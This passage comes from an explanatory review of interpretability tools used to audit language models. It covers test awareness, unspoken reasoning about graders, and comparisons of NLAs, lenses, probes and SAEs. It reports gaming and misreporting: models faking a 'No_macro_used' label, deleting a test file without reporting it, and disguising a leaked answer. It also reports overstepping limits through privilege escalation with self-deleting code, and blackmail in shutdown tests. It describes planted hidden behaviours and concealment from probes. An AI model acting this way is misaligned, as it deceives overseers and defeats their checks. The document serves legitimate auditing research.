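The researchers also compared the two methods at the start of about 94,000 turns in audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these. The lens score separated the flagged turns from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. That is reasonable agreement, but flagged turns are so rare that a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 20 false alarms for each flagged turn it found. The word "fictional" may also appear in the lens only because a conversation is about novels.

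Neel Nanda points out that agreement between the methods supports each of them somewhat, but that both rely on the structure of the model's word embeddings and so may share errors. If the lens picked up test awareness during an evaluation, he would be moderately more confident that the model had noticed the test.

### Does the recognition affect behaviour?

In a version of the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens readout included "leverage" and "scandal" at the passage about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It had already included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues selected 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "testing", and removed their directions from the middle layers at every position.

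The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined in the large majority of responses, but now wrote that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation.

Nanda doubts that the experiment isolates an unspoken belief. Removing these directions may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", and a model that has written "this is a test" is likely to act accordingly for the rest of its response. Deleting the words from the model's output vocabulary might have had much the same effect. Nanda still expects an unspoken belief to have some influence, because before the intervention the model never attempted blackmail even in the responses that did not mention a test, though there were only about 50 of those. Repeating the experiment with the words banned from the output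 but the activations unchanged would help to settle the question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report published with the model, describes a similar intervention. In 200 audit scenarios, the team subtracted three vectors related to being tested or watched. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and the model voiced less awareness of being tested or watched. Control vectors, built from unrelated pairs of sentences such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, had smaller effects in the same direction, though one reduced voiced awareness about as much. Steering also made the writing worse, so general damage to the model accounts for some of the change.

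In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often noticed a problem while reasoning but ignored it in its final answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested makes the model modestly more honest and thorough. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview became more willing to cooperate with misuse under the same kind of steering, but its scores for deception hardly changed.

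### Test awareness in pre-release audits

Anthropic now routinely uses such readings when it audits a model before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features among the tools used. The cases of the Russian answers and the rigged calculator, described earlier, came from that audit. In both, other evidence supported the NLA.

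For the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the team read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming response. They first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, breaks down the results:

| Where the team found test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
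| Nowhere | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the reading only | 6.5% |
| In the written output only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Most of the awareness was therefore unspoken. The model voiced awareness in 1.1% of turns, but the readings showed it in only about a quarter of those. The NLA had also missed voiced awareness on the blackmail test. In this case, timing may explain the misses, since the readings are taken at the colon before the response and the model may become suspicious later.

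The readings flagged seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in 465 real Claude Code transcripts. That is far below the rate in the audits, but the comparison is not quite fair because coding sessions are calmer than scenarios about shutdown or crime. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes conversations with real users.

The team also built a difference-of-means probe from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA. The card presents four transcripts that both methods flagged, each with a probe score in the top 5%. In one, the model worked for a credit union and inferred that a customer might be suicidal. Its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress, while the NLA descriptions mentioned an "AI safety test scenario". Agreement between the methods makes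 each case more credible, but anyone who searches many transcripts will find some that both methods flagged by chance.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used probes to compare audits with real Claude Code sessions. Audits based on real sessions were the hardest to distinguish from actual ones. About 30% of these audits scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probe could not tell the two apart. Other audits scored considerably higher. A probe may also respond to differences in the text unrelated to suspicion, so these scores are more useful for showing which audits look artificial than for counting how often the model notices an audit.

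### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, a program or another model often grades a model's work. A model whose reasoning takes the grader into account may learn to satisfy it without doing the task properly. The Mythos Preview card describes a training task that forbade macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its code. Although the model wrote nothing about grading, NLA descriptions at that line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and others contained speculation about what the grader would check.

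The false label is itself strong evidence, since it has no obvious purpose except to mislead a checker. An attentive reader could have suspected this from the code alone.

In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it, and did not mention the deletion in its report. Descriptions around the deletion referred to a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", and descriptions at roughly 10% of tokens mentioned a grader. However, the system prompt stated that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so the NLA could have picked up the idea from the text.

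SAE features partly supported the NLA's reading. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but the team found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect their SAE was too small to have learned one. They trust the NLA here because the theme recurred at so many tokens, but they did not test whether thoughts about the grader affected the model's behaviour. The closest thing to such a test is the reward-to-penalty experiment on Opus 4.6, described earlier, which used a toy setting.

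Anthropic looked for the same behaviour on a larger scale in Opus 4.8. The team sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, had an NLA describe 50 random activations from each, and used a Claude model to search the descriptions for reasoning about a grader. Around 5% of episodes contained such reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had not voiced it. A second classifier flagged the model as trying to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes. The 0.5% includes episodes where the prompt did mention grading, and thinking about it in those cases may be harmless.

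Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates. The 5% could be too low, because most tokens went unread. It could also be too high, because with 50 descriptions per episode, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of episodes. Anthropic says other early experiments make it fairly confident that the awareness isn't simply an artifact of the NLA, but the card doesn't describe those experiments. The rate is an average over training and may not apply to the finished model.

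Errors could also arise because the NLA and the models that grade its descriptions are all Claude models, and so may share assumptions about how a model under test would think. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 again reports significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, some of it unspoken.

### Concealed actions

Two transcripts from early versions of Mythos Preview involve covering up a forbidden action. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with higher privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The NLA described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The card reports that SAE features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active at the same time. The comment gives a plausible innocent reason for the deletion,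 so the reading adds information that the text lacks.

In the other transcript, a database search accidentally showed the model the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. But the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have caught this cover-up without the activations. Anthropic has not seen this kind of behaviour in the final version of the model.

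The Jacobian lens gave similar hints in the Opus 4.6 audit. The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and pretend it had found it. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the readout at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

A reading can also reveal an innocent reason for odd behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 once searched for interpretability research and received invented results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. While it read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. That would explain why it left the results out, but not why it made up research progress. This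 case impressed Nanda because the prompt-injection explanation was not obvious from the transcript.

### Catching invented results

When a model silently fabricates information, researchers at least know what it did. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks for Qwen3-8B, such as looking up a licence number or checking a status, and made them impossible by breaking a tool the model needed. They ran each task 24 times and kept those in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information without admitting it.

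They then averaged the activations over a window around the invented value and had an NLA describe the result 48 times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 0 to 10 for signs that the information was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". A score of 7 or more counted as a detection. On transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of descriptions reached that score.

Widening the window helped only until it extended past the invented passage. The results also varied so much between NLAs trained in the same way from different random seeds that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare their designs. An auditor who has trained only one NLA can't tell whether it is one of the better ones, so if its descriptions don't mention fabrication, that is only weak evidence that the model was honest. A detection is more informative but not conclusive, because although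 Qwen certainly invented the value, the claim that it recognised the value as false rests on the descriptions.

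## How do verbal descriptions, probes and sparse autoencoders compare on the same job?

Most of the tests so far applied a single method to its own set of models and questions. Some experiments instead keep the task fixed and change only the tools given to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model. Researchers usually plant a secret in the target model for the agent to find.

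### An audit for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward models, which grade answers during training. In the first stage, the training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as for chocolate in recipes and against sending users to a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

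The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know the original paper about this model. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and search the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models, not just notice a habit such as putting chocolate in recipes.

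Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and used the NLA to read the activations across the response. Some descriptions identified the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the "Assistant" token. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

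The grading may have slightly favored the NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric from earlier work. The researchers had added credit for evidence from the model's internals because they considered the original rubric unfair to such evidence. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

Another complication is that the NLA began as a copy of the target, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The NLA's own training text contained none of them, but the verbalizer could still have produced the Oxford study from knowledge stored in its weights instead of from the activations, as an activation oracle made from Qwen did with facts about Tiananmen Square. This makes the source of the answer less certain, though the advantage is legitimate because an auditor of a real model could also start from the target's weights.

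### Why the SAE found chocolate but not the cause

The researchers trained the SAE on generic text too, at the same layer as the NLA. Auditors who used it cited features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. Generic text contains many recipes and probably very little about biases in reward models, so training was unlikely to produce a feature for the broader concept. The verbalizer could describe that concept in words without a dedicated feature.

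In an earlier version of this audit, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE worked partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

The NLA had a similar weakness when it read the wrong layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The earlier research had found no such features in later layers either, so the general concept may no longer have been readable there. This also suggests that the successful NLA's descriptions did not come only from its own weights, since the NLAs for the later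 layer presumably started from the same weights.

The researchers trained their main NLAs for other Claude models at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. An auditor who used that depth here would probably have missed the cause. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) takes little enough compute to try at many layers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease biased reward models.

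### When searching the data worked better

NLAs also improved results for auditors who could search all the training data, while SAEs did not. But when auditors could search only the text from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and adding an NLA did not improve their results. That text contained the invented documents, which an auditor who searched for "reward model" found almost immediately, and using the NLA mostly distracted from searching.

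Auditors with all the data did worse than those with only the first-stage text because they expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages and mainly searched there. Search is hard to outperform when a document states the cause and the auditor looks in the right place. With a naturally misaligned model, such documents may be extremely rare or may not exist.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

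Testing a tool on a single target can make it seem better or worse than it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

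With ordinary chat alone, the behaviour was identified in 35.5% of runs. The best tool reached 58.0% without reading any activations. This tool has a second model write the beginnings of many varied texts, which the target continues outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or alter activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the strongest of these tools, while the logit lens and SAEs helped little. On models whose training explicitly penalized confessions, average success was more than three percentage points lower with activation tools than with chat alone.

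SAEs made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor detected this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two prompting tools.

A relevant reading doesn't help if the auditor doesn't follow it up. One target model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger auditor might narrow it, although reading tools produced no gain in the CHIVE experiments, even with three much stronger agents.

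Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but did not train them against the output of probes or verbal descriptions. Training a model against the output of such a method can teach it to represent the unwanted content in a form the method misses. If the method then doesn't detect the content, that is weaker evidence that the content is gone.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that scores in such audits can depend on how researchers planted the behaviour, and the large differences between training methods also support this.

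### A word list in place of a description

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an auditor could do its job with the J-lens alone. They gave the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model in the transcripts had been thinking. The auditor could request a reading at any token. Depending on the condition, the reading came from an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or the J-lens, which returned its top 25 words at one layer. A judge scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the evidence.

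The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts: the blackmail test, the carrot couplet, the rigged calculator, and a geometry problem in which the model repeatedly worked out the right answer, 24, but kept writing 48. The J-lens did modestly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one.

On the prompt that rewarded even numbers, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the NLA scored 10.0. One claim was about whether the model suspected a test and knew its answer had achieved a hidden goal. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor reasonably judged too vague to settle this.

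On the English prompt that got a Russian answer, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. At the tokens before "vodka", where the NLA had already mentioned Russian, the J-lens list contained nothing specifically Russian. The auditor therefore concluded that the model had not yet represented the user as Russian. The earlier test with "champagne" suggests that this conclusion was wrong.

The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because the answers counted as correct came from the NLA paper. If the researchers had accepted a wrong NLA description, the J-lens would lose points for disagreeing with it. The test therefore shows that a word list can often support the same conclusions as an NLA, but it can't show which method is more accurate.

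### Finding secret words

Secret-word tests can be scored more objectively. Karvonen and colleagues compared their activation oracles with methods that earlier researchers had tuned by hand for each task. On the Taboo versions of Gemma 2 9B, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. In another task, Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction that appeared in the prompt only in encoded form. The oracle identified this instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method, also based on the logit lens.

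In a third task, a model had learned to assume its user's gender but deny knowing it. Here too, the oracle beat the best earlier interpretability method, which used SAE features.

The oracle needed only one direct question, while the earlier methods took up to four steps. However, the researchers wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. On one of the three tasks, the oracle did no better than a method that doesn't read activations and instead has the model complete a user message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

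### What fine-tuning changed

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell from the activations of six models what fine-tuning had changed. The models had learned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. The specialized method for this job, the activation difference lens, combines an untrained verbalizer with steering. Researchers have to tune the steering for each model using about 100 trial outputs.

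An activation oracle did about as well without such tuning, although it was not trained on differences between models. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, meaning the auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that the model was misaligned. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues added an NLA to the comparison, using three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The black-box auditor in their table had no access to activations but could send up to five prompts to the models. Grades are on a scale of 1 to 5 and are averaged over five runs.

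| Fine-tuned on | Difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three ways of reading activations beat the black-box auditor on average. The order of the top two is uncertain, because there were only three models and the oracle was ahead on one of them. The NLA's main problem was that its descriptions usually opened with a genre label, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The labels recurred in nearly every description and the subject did not, so the auditor tended to mistake the style for the main change.

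The NLA was more successful with secret words. It named them most reliably from activation differences at tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt and the markers around it. Those activations are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor can read them without designing a prompt or letting the model respond. But the NLA mentioned "book" for every Taboo model and "song" for many of them, so an auditor should check whether a suspicious word also appears for other models.

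Training the NLA further on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on new versions of Qwen. On Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### What a reading costs

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, activations of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The approximate number of additions and multiplications needed to read one activation is:

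| Method | Main computation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One dot product | 8 thousand |
| SAE with 65,536 features | One matrix multiplication | 540 million |
| J-lens | One matrix multiplication, then the unembedding | 1.1 billion |
| NLA | Writing 500 tokens | 8 trillion |

The last figure assumes two operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, an NLA description takes about 15,000 times as much computation as an SAE reading and a billion times as much as a probe. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it is impractical to cover much longer transcripts this way and infeasible to read every token of a large training run, though they think probes and SAEs might scale that far.

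Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 graphics processors, or 576 H100-hours, not counting the warm start. It raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 H100-hours, and one for Llama 3.3 70B in 90 hours on the newer H200. An oracle can also give a short answer, so each reading may take much less compute than an NLA description.

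Reusing an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model avoids training a new one for each. But Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

### Choosing a method

Probes are rarely used in these audits because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. When auditors do know, a probe is usually the better choice, since it takes far less compute and narrowly trained oracles have not consistently outperformed probes.

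| Method | Labels needed | Open-ended discovery | Risk of invented content | Non-linear information | Cost per reading | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary lens | None | Yes, mostly single tokens | Low, but some words are spurious | Mostly missed | Low | Finding intermediate steps |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | None, but it may detect the wrong property | Missed | Very low | Monitoring a known property |
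| SAE | None | Yes, within its dictionary | Low, but labels may be wrong | Mostly missed | Low | Finding unexpected cues |
| Activation oracle | For training | Limited by the question | High | Possibly included | Moderate to high | Asking about a specific suspicion |
| NLA | None, but it needs example summaries | Yes | High | Possibly included | Very high | Suggesting hypotheses |

The entries on non-linear information are mostly theoretical. A verbalizer might be flexible enough to read such information, but that flexibility also lets it produce conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. An auditor can save compute and reduce this risk by using an NLA on a few transcripts to identify a possible problem, then training a probe on labelled examples to check for it in the rest.
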